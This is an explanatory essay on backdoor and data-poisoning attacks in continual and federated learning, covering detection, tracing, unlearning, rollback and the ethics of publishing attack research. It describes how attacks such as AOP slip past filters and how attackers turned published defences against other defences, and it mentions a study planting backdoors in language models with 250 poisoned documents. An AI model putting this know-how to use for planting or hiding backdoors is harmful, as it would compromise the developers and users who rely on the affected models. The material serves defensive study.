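A server in federated learning cannot sort pictures or check their labels. For this case, Shuaiqi Wang, Hayase and colleagues designed a defence that trains two models in parallel, described in *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022). One model learns from all participants without protection, which helps preserve ordinary accuracy. The other learns only from participants left after suspicious ones are filtered out, and its training stops early to limit the backdoor.

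The early stopping addresses a problem specific to long training. A filter that misses a little poison in each round may work over five tasks but fail over fifty, because the effects can add up until the backdoor works.

### Detecting one poisoned task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who can alter the data of only one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. A supplier who delivers a whole task is in a similar position. But their attacker degrades correctly labelled images, for example by blurring them, to lower accuracy in general rather than to plant a backdoor.

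On CIFAR-100, blurring every image in one task reduced LwF's final accuracy from 49 to 39 per cent. A developer might not notice the cause while training, because the images set aside to check accuracy came from the same supplier and were blurred too.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore measure how much a task changes the model. The program runs the task's images through the model before and after training and compares the average activity in each layer. If c_l is the total change over the first l of L layers, the result is an angle α:

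tan α = (c_L − c₁) / (L − 1)

A larger angle means a larger change per layer. To set a warning threshold, the developer trains repeatedly on an early task that is assumed to be clean, using different random starting points. If the angle for a later task exceeds the threshold, the developer restores the weights saved before that task and skips its data. This requires no images from earlier suppliers.

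The best of five thresholds detected 85 per cent of the tasks where the attacker had degraded every class and 70 per cent of those where the attacker had degraded half of them. It wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of clean tasks.

Such warnings are less reliable when attacks are rare. The paper describes a test set in which 8 per cent of tasks were poisoned, but the percentages it reports fit 20 poisoned and 45 clean tasks, or about 31 per cent poisoned. In that test, 14 of the 15 warnings about half-degraded tasks were correct. With the same error rates, about 73 per cent of warnings would be correct if 8 per cent of tasks were poisoned. If only 1 per cent were poisoned, about 24 per cent of warnings would be correct, and most of the deliveries a developer rejected would be clean.

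The method would probably miss AOP. The degraded images had to make up most of the affected classes to do much harm, so training on them changed the model noticeably. With ten ImageNet-R tasks, AOP poisons only 25 of about 2,400 images in one task, so the average activity might hardly differ from that of a clean task. Skipping a task is also a problem when several suppliers contribute to it, because the model then learns none of their classes.

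*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also focuses on lost accuracy. Its attacker adds noise to the features the model is most sensitive to, and its "robust feature defense" reduced the damage over 100 tasks made from CIFAR-100. The learner was a pre-trained vision transformer with one trainable layer, which is closer to current systems than the small networks in many older studies. But the paper reports accuracy and not ASR, so its results do not show whether the defence would stop a backdoor.

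### Watching and pruning prompts

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two defences for prompt-based learners but did not test either of them.

The developer could monitor which prompts the system selects during use. DualPrompt's selections differed between triggered and clean images, so an unusual concentration on a few prompts could be a warning sign.

Counting how often each prompt is used would reveal an attack only if triggered pictures were fairly common. Five triggered pictures among the 10,000 at the supermarket's tills could change a prompt's share by at most 0.05 percentage points. It might work better to check pictures individually and flag those that use a prompt rarely used for clean pictures. But this might also flag an unusual variety of apple, and the normal pattern of prompt use could change after every task.

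Unusual prompt selections should be easy to notice in L2P, because Thede and colleagues found that it chooses nearly the same prompts for most clean images. It is less certain that L2P chooses different prompts for triggered images, since Nguyen and colleagues published evidence of this only for DualPrompt and its variant. CODA-Prompt uses all its prompts for every image, so a developer would have to monitor the prompts' weights instead. An attacker who expected such checks could look for a trigger that leaves the selection looking normal.

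The developer could also delete prompts that the model rarely selects for clean images. This adapts fine-pruning, an older defence that removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. The model would then have to use other prompts for a triggered image, and might classify it correctly.

The developer could prune rarely used prompts without storing old images, by counting how often each prompt is selected during training and keeping only the counts. On ImageNet-R, AOP's 25 poisoned images would hardly affect counts from 24,000 images. But a rarely used prompt may be important for a small class, so deleting it could make the model forget an honest supplier's data.

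Pruning would do little if the backdoor is mainly in the shared classifier, as the success of feature shift tuning suggests. Pruning a model attacked with AOP would help to settle this. If removing only the prompts the model tends to select for triggered images sharply reduced the ASR, that would be better evidence for prompt steering than the published selection plots.

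## How can data suppliers be checked and damage repaired?

A developer whose filters may miss poisoned images can still control how it buys, stores and combines data, and can prepare to repair the model. The US National Security Agency published advice on this with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers AI systems in general, but it calls for fresh checks whenever new data enter a model, which in continual learning means before every task.

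### Records and signatures

A provenance record contains where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, in which staff can add entries but not alter old ones. Each file also gets a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A digital signature shows who vouched for a version. Anyone who revises a file signs the revision, and a cropped or resized picture becomes a new entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the database.

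If the developer also signs the replay buffer, these measures would hinder the attacker in the study by Ariffin and colleagues, who rewrites samples stored there. They would not stop AOP, because its supplier adds the trigger before delivery, so a poisoned apple photograph carries a valid signature. They would also miss the insider in the Amnesia study, who changes which stored samples the program replays without altering any of them.

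Hashes are especially useful when a supplier delivers a list of web links instead of files, because anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures behind its links. According to the NSA, an attacker can often gain enough control of such a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If the list includes a hash for each picture, the developer can discard any picture that has changed.

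NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A dishonest supplier would presumably sign anyway, and an honest supplier that resells other people's photographs may not know that some of them are compromised.

### Inspecting each delivery

The guidance advises developers to check data before accepting them and to look for anomalies before each training run. These checks could catch a supplier who labels plums as cherries, or one who poisons most of a small delivery. NIST cautions that such filtering works less well when the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. It also cites a finding that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, apples in shops often have stickers, so a developer can't tell from the photographs alone whether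 Supplier A's blue sticker is a trigger or a brand label.

Monitoring the finished model has a similar weakness. NSA suggests that gradual changes in performance usually indicate drift, a natural change in the data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. But a backdoor may cause neither kind of change. AOP lowered average accuracy by at most one point, so this rule would probably not detect it.

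### Limits and second sources

A developer could also limit how much of a class comes from one supplier, although the NSA guidance sets no such limit. This would hinder attacks that need a large share of the data, such as the one by Kang and colleagues, which altered 40 per cent of each task. It would do little to protect L2P from AOP, which needed only five images. The developer would need 30 suppliers for a class of 120 images to keep each supplier below five images.

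Any limit should therefore apply to the number of samples as well as their share. NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. This may not work, because extra clean text did not neutralise a fixed number of poisoned documents in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Limits per supplier also assume that the developer knows who the suppliers are. One person with many accounts could evade a limit on each account. NIST describes real poisoning attacks on systems that kept learning from material sent in by the public. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many variants of a ransomware program through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. NIST does not describe these attacks as backdoors, but they relied on continual updates.

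If a second source covers the same class, the developer can compare the two. For data collected from the web, NSA proposes accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. This doesn't work directly for two suppliers of apple photos, because they photograph different apples. The developer could instead train a separate model on each supplier's data and combine the models' predictions by vote. NIST lists a related method, which splits the training data into separate parts, among the defences with mathematical guarantees.

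A developer can train a separate model on each supplier's data and have the models vote. If three suppliers each cover every class and one plants a backdoor, the other two models should outvote the third on triggered pictures. However, each model learns from only a third of the data, and an attacker who controls two suppliers wins the vote. Voting also fails in AOP's setting, where only one supplier delivers the target class. Even there, a few apple photographs from another source would help the developer test whether the model has become worse at recognising ordinary apples.

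### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a till classifies cherries as apples and the staff suspect a trigger, the method in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) can find the training samples responsible. It groups the training samples by their effect on the model's weights, then approximately reverses the effect of one group at a time. If this does not affect the wrong answer, it rules out the group. It repeats this until it can rule out no more samples, and provenance records then link those that remain to a supplier.

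The researchers tested six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, three of them clean-label. In every case, more than 98.4 per cent of the samples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8 per cent of the poisoned samples. If that detection rate held for AOP, the program would on average miss less than one of 25 poisoned images. One image would probably not sustain the backdoor in L2P, since two gave an ASR of only 14 per cent.

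The method requires the suspicious input and the full training set, which a continual learner may no longer have. If the developer has deleted the apple photographs, the search can at best rule out the other suppliers. Shan and colleagues also limit the method to the attack that caused the observed error, so a second backdoor could go unnoticed.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, address the problem of deleted data. At several points during training, their program stores a compressed gradient for each training sample. After a suspicious error, it gives each sample z the score

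score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(x))

where x is the misclassified input, gₜ a gradient at checkpoint t, ηₜ the learning rate and cos the cosine similarity. A high score means that training on z moved the weights in a direction that also favoured the wrong answer. The supplier's score is the average of its k highest sample scores.

Averaging only a supplier's highest scores makes a small attack easier to detect than averaging all of them, because most of the clean samples are left out. Suppose five of a supplier's 500 photographs score 0.8 and the rest score 0.1. The average of all 500 is 0.107, close to an honest supplier's 0.1, but the average of the top five is 0.8.

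Rose and colleagues also found that tracing by reversal can fail when two suppliers deliver the same poison. If one supplier's influence is removed, the other's still sustains the backdoor, so both may appear innocent. Gradient scores avoid this problem because a sample's score at a given checkpoint does not depend on how many copies of it exist.

Rose and colleagues tested *UTrace* mainly with ten data owners, up to four of them dishonest, whose data had nearly the same mix of classes. Tracing could be less reliable when only one supplier delivers apples. Gradients in the final classifier depend heavily on the label, so that supplier's photographs might score high for any cherry that the model calls an apple, even when no attack caused the error. To limit false accusations, the researchers set their warning threshold using ordinary errors by clean models. A supermarket would need to set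 a separate threshold for each class.

### Making the model forget the backdoor

A developer with good evidence of a backdoor can try to remove it by further training. Plain fine-tuning failed against AOP, and FST succeeded but reduced accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* presents BI-BAU, a method that aims to cause catastrophic forgetting of the backdoor alone. It treats the legitimate task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks learned in sequence. Ideally, the repair moves the weights in the opposite direction to the changes caused by the backdoor, and at right angles to the changes caused by the legitimate task.

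Like I-BAU, BI-BAU trains the model to resist harmful changes to clean pictures, but it also tries to make these changes resemble the backdoor's trigger while keeping each picture's content recognisable. An EWC penalty protects the weights that matter for the legitimate task. A second penalty has the opposite purpose. In simplified form, it is

1 / (1 + Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²)

where θᵢ* is a weight's value in the backdoored model and Fᵢ its importance for the altered pictures. This penalty shrinks as the important weights move away from their old values, so minimising it encourages forgetting.

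The main tests used ResNet-18 models trained once on CIFAR-10, and the defender had 5 per cent of the clean training data. After each repair, the researchers tried to revive the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning the model on data that contained a few poisoned samples. In continual learning, the dishonest supplier's next delivery could revive it in the same way. The table shows averages over ten attacks. Its BI-BAU results are for the version that does not need to know the target class.

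| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after attempted revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| SAU, an earlier method | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM, an earlier method | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with real backdoor samples | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

SAU seemed fairly successful until the revival test, so a low ASR right after a repair is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. BI-BAU did much better, but the revived ASR was still 21 per cent for Narcissus and 34 per cent for SIG, another clean-label attack. Even after fine-tuning with real backdoor samples, one attack recovered to an ASR of 71 per cent.

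A test on four attacks supports the paper's explanation. Including the two terms that target the backdoor, one of which is the reversed penalty, lowered the average revived ASR from 75 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy by about six points on average. The loss was eight points for a vision transformer, and nearly 18 against attacks the researchers designed to make the backdoor's features resemble those of the target class. AOP might be similarly difficult, but they did not test it. They used 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 250 images per class, while the developer in the larger FST test had 5 per cent of ImageNet-R, or only six images per class. BI-BAU's accuracy might therefore be considerably lower on a learner with 200 classes and little stored data.

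### Five deliveries, one of them poisoned

In a new version of the supermarket example, five suppliers each deliver 1,000 photographs covering two classes. The supermarket saves a checkpoint after every task. After the fifth task, it discovers that supplier B poisoned its carrot photographs in the second delivery.

The supermarket could roll back to the checkpoint from before the poisoned delivery, when the model had learned only the first task and recognised only apples and pears. It would then have to train the model on replacement photographs of carrots and leeks and repeat the last three tasks. Alternatively, it could keep the current model and try to remove the backdoor. The table is based on the assumption that this takes 5 per cent as many clean photographs as the original training, as in the BI-BAU tests.

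| | Rollback and retraining | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 3,000 photographs from the last three deliveries and 1,000 replacements | About 250 clean photographs covering all ten classes |
| Work lost | Four of the five rounds of training | No full rounds, but the repair takes time and may lower accuracy |
| Remaining uncertainty | Another supplier may also have cheated | Another supplier may have cheated, and supplier B's backdoor may survive |

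Rollback is the safer choice if the supermarket still has the later deliveries, because the restored weights contain nothing learned from supplier B. If it deleted them, it needs 4,000 new photographs, and targeted removal becomes more attractive. If the supermarket had discovered the poison immediately after the second task, it would have had to repeat only one round.

A rollback has to restore everything the learner saved, not just its weights. If the supermarket restored the old weights but kept the current replay buffer, training on supplier B's photographs in that buffer could put the backdoor back. If the learner uses a prompt pool, frequent checkpoints take little space because only the prompts, keys and classifier need saving.

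A third option is to use a learner with a separate module for each task. The supermarket could then delete supplier B's module and its stored class averages, and lose only the ability to recognize carrots and leeks. But in the system by Lin and colleagues, this might not remove all of supplier B's influence, because earlier modules help relabel suspicious images in later deliveries.

While it decides, the supermarket could have staff confirm every "carrot" at the tills. It should also save the pictures that caused wrong answers, because tracing starts from such a picture. A triggered photograph of cherries with the correct label can also help train the model to ignore the trigger. Supplier B's poisoned photographs are less suitable for this because they do show carrots, so training on them unchanged would reinforce the backdoor.

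### Deleting data and keeping evidence

A developer that trains on a hospital's scans may have promised to delete the data that an investigation would need. NSA's guidance raises a similar problem, because it recommends records that help identify the source of malicious data but also says that developers should not store suspicious data. It makes sense to keep such data out of the training database, but if developers destroy every copy, investigators lose the evidence.

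As a compromise, the developer can keep each delivery in a locked archive for an agreed period, separate from the training data. A longer period allows more time to discover an attack, but also leaves patients' scans exposed to theft for longer. Alternatively, the hospital could keep the originals while the developer keeps their signed hashes. In an investigation, the developer could use the hashes to detect whether the hospital had substituted clean files, although a dishonest hospital could still claim to have lost the originals.

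Stored gradients would allow tracing after the scans are deleted, but they are computed from the scans and may reveal something about them. *UTrace* uses cryptography to split the gradients among several organisations so that no single one can read them. This protects privacy better than an ordinary archive but makes tracing slower and more complicated.

Deletion may also weaken deterrence. Shan and colleagues argue that the risk of being identified discourages attackers, because an investigation has to succeed only once. A supplier who knows that the developer deletes everything after each task has less reason to fear being identified.

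Even when the developer must delete the scans, it can usually keep a list of which supplier's delivery went into which checkpoint. The list needs no patient data, and without it the developer would not know how far to roll back the model.

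## Does publishing attack methods help or harm security?

Developers can prepare for an attack like AOP because researchers published it, but dishonest suppliers can read the same paper. Publication improves security if it helps defenders more than attackers, and the researchers who published the attacks believe it does.

### The researchers' own reasons

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help attackers, but they expect strong defences to emerge and conclude that the benefits of publishing outweigh the harm. They emphasise the benefit of awareness, particularly among developers who train on private data from several suppliers. They don't explain why effective defences should emerge or how long this might take. The only defence that removed AOP's backdoor in their tests, feature shift tuning, has drawbacks and dates from 2023, so developers already had it.

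Guo and colleagues similarly say they want to expose weaknesses so that others can build stronger defences. They stress that they ran all their experiments in isolated environments, which prevents accidents during the research but not harm from someone who copies the attack later. They also released their complete code, with the scripts and data needed to reproduce the results, citing the open-science policy of USENIX Security, the conference that accepted their paper. Their ethics section does not mention a private warning to Hugging Face or anyone else before publication.

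Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave a fuller justification in October 2025 when it announced the study by Souly and colleagues. The study, a joint project with the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and a research group at Oxford, found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

Anthropic concedes that publishing might encourage people to try such attacks, but argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender can inspect the data and the trained model, and the defender is more likely to inspect them if it knows the attack is practical. In continual learning, the developer loses much of this advantage once it deletes the data.

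Anthropic also thinks that the results help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting data into the training set rather than working out how many documents to write. Someone who could get one web page into the set could make that page longer, although the announcement doesn't report a test of whether one long page works as well as many short ones. A data supplier doesn't have this difficulty, because the developer has already agreed to train on its photographs. The supplier may lack a method that works with correct labels and survives later tasks, and the AOP paper describes one. Anthropic's argument therefore supports publishing its own study more than it supports publishing AOP.

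Publishing can also alert defenders to attacks they believe to be impossible. Developers who assumed that large amounts of clean text would dilute a few hundred poisoned documents had little reason to search for them. Correcting this assumption is useful to developers but does little to help an attacker design a harmful backdoor. Anthropic notes that real attackers would have to get past later training and targeted defences.

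### More attackers or better defences

When an attack is published, developers learn that a weakness exists, and researchers can test defences on a real attack instead of guessing what an attacker might do. But publication also saves attackers work. Nguyen and colleagues had to work out how to design AOP's trigger, whereas someone with their paper can follow the same steps in about twelve hours of computing.

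A simple calculation shows how these effects compete. Let a be the number of suppliers who are both willing and able to attack, and m the share of attacks that get past developers' checks. Then

successful attacks = a × m

Better defences don't guarantee fewer successful attacks if publication also increases the number of suppliers who can attack. In a hypothetical case, 20 suppliers could each carry out one attack before publication, and 90 per cent of attacks would succeed, for a total of 18. If publication raises the number of capable suppliers to 100, developers have to stop more than 82 per cent of attacks for the total to fall below 18.

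Publishing an attack method could do harm for a few years even if it improves security in the end. The number of capable attackers can rise as soon as a paper appears, but the share of attacks that succeed falls only after someone has developed a defence and developers have adopted it.

Supporters of publication reply that secrecy doesn't work. If attackers would discover the method anyway, publishing it hardly raises the risk of an attack, and withholding it only keeps defenders uninformed. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a similar dispute from 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do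 the same.

Shevlane and Dafoe are not convinced by this argument, because secrecy may still stop the many attackers who have less skill and computing power than the most capable ones. What the researchers withhold also matters, since many people can rebuild a program from a paper, but far fewer could have come up with the paper's idea themselves.

### How easily defenders can respond

Shevlane and Dafoe think that disclosing flaws in ordinary software often helps security. The vendor can usually fix the code within weeks and distribute the fix automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

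Flaws in locks can be hard to fix after they are published. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of acting irresponsibly.

Backdoors fall somewhere in between. AOP exploits the fact that a model learns from its suppliers' data, so no single correction removes the weakness. Some protection could still spread easily through software updates. If the maintainers of a continual-learning library added the label check by Lin and colleagues to their next version, every developer who installed it would be protected against some backdoors, although not against AOP. An update also can't remove a backdoor that a model has already learned.

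Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Much of their argument concerns AI that deceives people, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Such deception would be hard to defend against because people rely on familiar voices every day. A backdoor attacks a technical system, which a developer can change more easily than a social habit. The conclusion therefore does not transfer directly to backdoors, but the questions behind it are still useful.

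### Who gains from the knowledge

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

An apple grower with no machine-learning experience probably couldn't carry out the AOP attack even with the paper. A well-funded laboratory might have found a similar method without the paper, since Narcissus has been public since 2022. A data company with one or two machine-learning engineers falls between them. It could use a public image collection, a public pre-trained model, and code that other researchers have released for prompt-based learners. Nguyen and colleagues used some of that code.

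Defenders also differ in how much they depend on published research. Shevlane and Dafoe think a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, would probably discover a weakness in its own systems independently. A hospital or a supermarket chain depends more on published research, but to benefit directly it needs someone who reads the paper and can act on it. Otherwise the warning has to reach it through its software or through guidance like that of the NSA. Nguyen and colleagues hope to raise awareness, but capable attackers may therefore learn the method before small developers learn of the threat.

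Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do. They reject basing the decision on the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that one paper makes little difference because somebody else would soon publish the same result. AOP illustrates the problem with judging each paper alone. Other researchers' attack, Narcissus, faded in one setting, and AOP adapted it into a lasting attack on continual learning.

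Their framework deliberately covers only the effects of publication on security and leaves out other benefits, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories. A paper on backdoors might, for instance, improve researchers' understanding of why networks forget. Someone could therefore accept that a publication slightly harms security and still think it was right to publish.

### Whether real attackers use academic methods

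Published attacks can only do harm if someone uses them. In their position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) doubt that this happens much, citing abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. They write that security practitioners have therefore not made defences against academic attacks a priority.

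If they are right, the arguments on both sides of the debate are somewhat weaker. Publishing an elaborate attack does little harm if criminals prefer easier methods, but it also does less good than Nguyen and colleagues expect, because practitioners who mostly face simple attacks have little reason to prepare for elaborate ones.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion detectors, makes a similar point. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who observed that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a detector. It adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients and that operators do not design these systems for outsiders to query.

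These obstacles hardly affect AOP. The attacker computes gradients on their own computer, using a surrogate learner, and never needs to query the developer's model. The observation also concerns attackers who disguise an input at test time, not suppliers who poison training data.

Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change. An attacker could use much the same strategy without them by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Gradients make the search more efficient by identifying the changes that matter most. Real attackers could therefore borrow ideas from academic work even if the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues is literally true.

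The attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues describe could carry out some simple attacks on continual learning. Supplier A can put blue stickers on apples without computing gradients, as long as it has the idea that a model might learn the sticker. That idea has been public for years, so keeping new papers secret would not prevent the attack. For simple attacks like this, publishing defences seems clearly useful. It is harder to decide whether to publish methods like AOP, which make an attack more difficult to detect and more likely to last.

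The system around a model can also make an academic attack unattractive. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, whereas in practice a model is one part of a larger system. At a self-service till, for instance, someone with enough access to add AOP's trigger to the camera's pictures might be able to change the price directly, and would then not need a backdoor. The attack makes more sense where people upload their own pictures, because anyone can add the trigger beforehand.

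### What other researchers did with published attacks

Lin and colleagues tested their defence on Red Alarm, the older BadNets and the latent attack by Guo and colleagues. This is direct evidence that defenders use published attacks. Without them, Lin and colleagues would have had to invent their own, and defenders might design attacks that are too easy to stop.

However, the work by Lin and colleagues does not show a net gain in security. They measured their results on research datasets, and a defence reduces real attacks only if developers adopt it. They also did not test AOP, although it had been public since 2024. That test would have been more relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' prediction that strong defences will emerge.

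Detailed publication also lets readers find mistakes. The table in AOP's supplement shows that the text overstates the attack's success at a very low poisoning rate. Without that table, developers would have overestimated the threat. Rerunning Guo and colleagues' code might show which of their two conflicting sets of figures on neuron stability is correct.

Publication also helps attack researchers. *BadGCL* adapted the latent attack and used it as a benchmark for its own, stronger attack on graph networks. Such work may eventually help defenders, but it produces a better attack first.

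Even a published defence can help an attacker. Guo and colleagues used one defence, Neural Cleanse, to help their backdoor survive another, I-BAU. With Neural Cleanse they found a pattern like the one a defender might discover, then trained the model to classify pictures with that pattern correctly. To evade SentiNet, they trained the model so that its attention map for a triggered picture resembled the one for a clean picture.

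Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Grover's developers also built a detector. When they used it to filter Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. Similarly, a dishonest supplier planting a backdoor could test its photographs on a copy of the developer's filter before delivery.

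Keeping defences secret also has a drawback, because other researchers cannot look for their weaknesses. A developer can instead use a published filter but keep its thresholds private and choose at random which images staff inspect. A supplier could then prepare for the general method but would not know exactly what its delivery had to pass.

The benefits of publishing an attack are much easier to observe than the harm. Lin and colleagues cite the paper when they use an attack to test a defence, but a supplier who uses the attack to poison photographs won't cite it, and the developer may never notice the backdoor. Counting the known uses of a published attack therefore makes publication look safer than it is.

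### How much to publish, and when

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between basic findings, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A new insight helps highly skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled attackers more, because skilled ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Trained models mainly help people who cannot afford the computing, and that cost is a minor obstacle for AOP.

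**Full release** lets defenders test against the exact attack rather than an imitation that might be weaker. Guo and colleagues fully released both of their attacks. Full release is riskier for the blind task backdoor, which consists of altered training code, because the released files may be close to what an attacker would plant in a public repository. The attacker would still have to get developers to copy the code, and the sites that host such repositories could use the released files to search for copies.

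**Publishing findings without code** makes an attack harder to repeat. The December 2024 version of the AOP paper gives step-by-step algorithms and training settings but does not announce a code release, so a reader has to write the program. That takes some skill, though less than it did when Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020, before language models could turn a detailed description into working code. They warn that a paper without code often leads others to do the work that makes the method easier to apply.

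Researchers could publish only an attack's success rates and the conditions under which it works. Developers would still learn that one supplier can affect every other supplier's classes. But they would have to trust the figures, and other researchers could not test a defence against the attack.

Delay is useful only if someone prepares a defence in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over several months and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 objected that delays for software flaws often last only about a month. Those delays give a vendor time to fix the flaw, but no vendor is responsible for AOP, so a fixed delay might pass without progress. Researchers could instead release the code once a defence has passed independent tests, with a final deadline so that defenders are not left without the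 code indefinitely.

Private notice before publication works best when one organisation can fix the problem. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI could change for all its customers. Hugging Face would be an obvious organisation to warn about the checkpoint attack by Guo and colleagues, although it does not control every site that shares models. AOP's potential victims are much harder to reach, because no public list shows which companies train prompt-based learners on data from several suppliers. Nguyen and colleagues could still have warned the maintainers of the six learners they attacked, who are well placed to add checks.

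Restricted access is another compromise. For several months, researchers could get Grover's larger trained model only by emailing its developers, who later released it to everyone. Attack researchers could similarly share code only with people who test defences, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, which may exclude small developers and independent researchers. Restrictions of this kind could not cover papers published at USENIX Security, such as the one by Guo and colleagues in August 2025, because USENIX makes all the papers freely available once the event begins.

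Whether to restrict an attack's code depends partly on what an attacker still needs after reading the paper. Someone who copies the latent task backdoor also has to get developers to download a poisoned checkpoint. A supplier who copies AOP already has a customer for its photographs, so a working program would remove one of the last obstacles. The case for restricting code is therefore stronger for AOP than for Guo and colleagues' attack, at least until developers have a defence that does not require old images from every supplier.

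Researchers can also make publication more useful for security by doing more of the defensive work first. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest preparing defensive tools and advice and releasing them earlier or more widely than the attack. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, already had the attacked models and the triggers, so they could have tested prompt monitoring and pruning with little extra work. Developers would then have had a working defence on the day the attack became public, or known not to rely on those methods.
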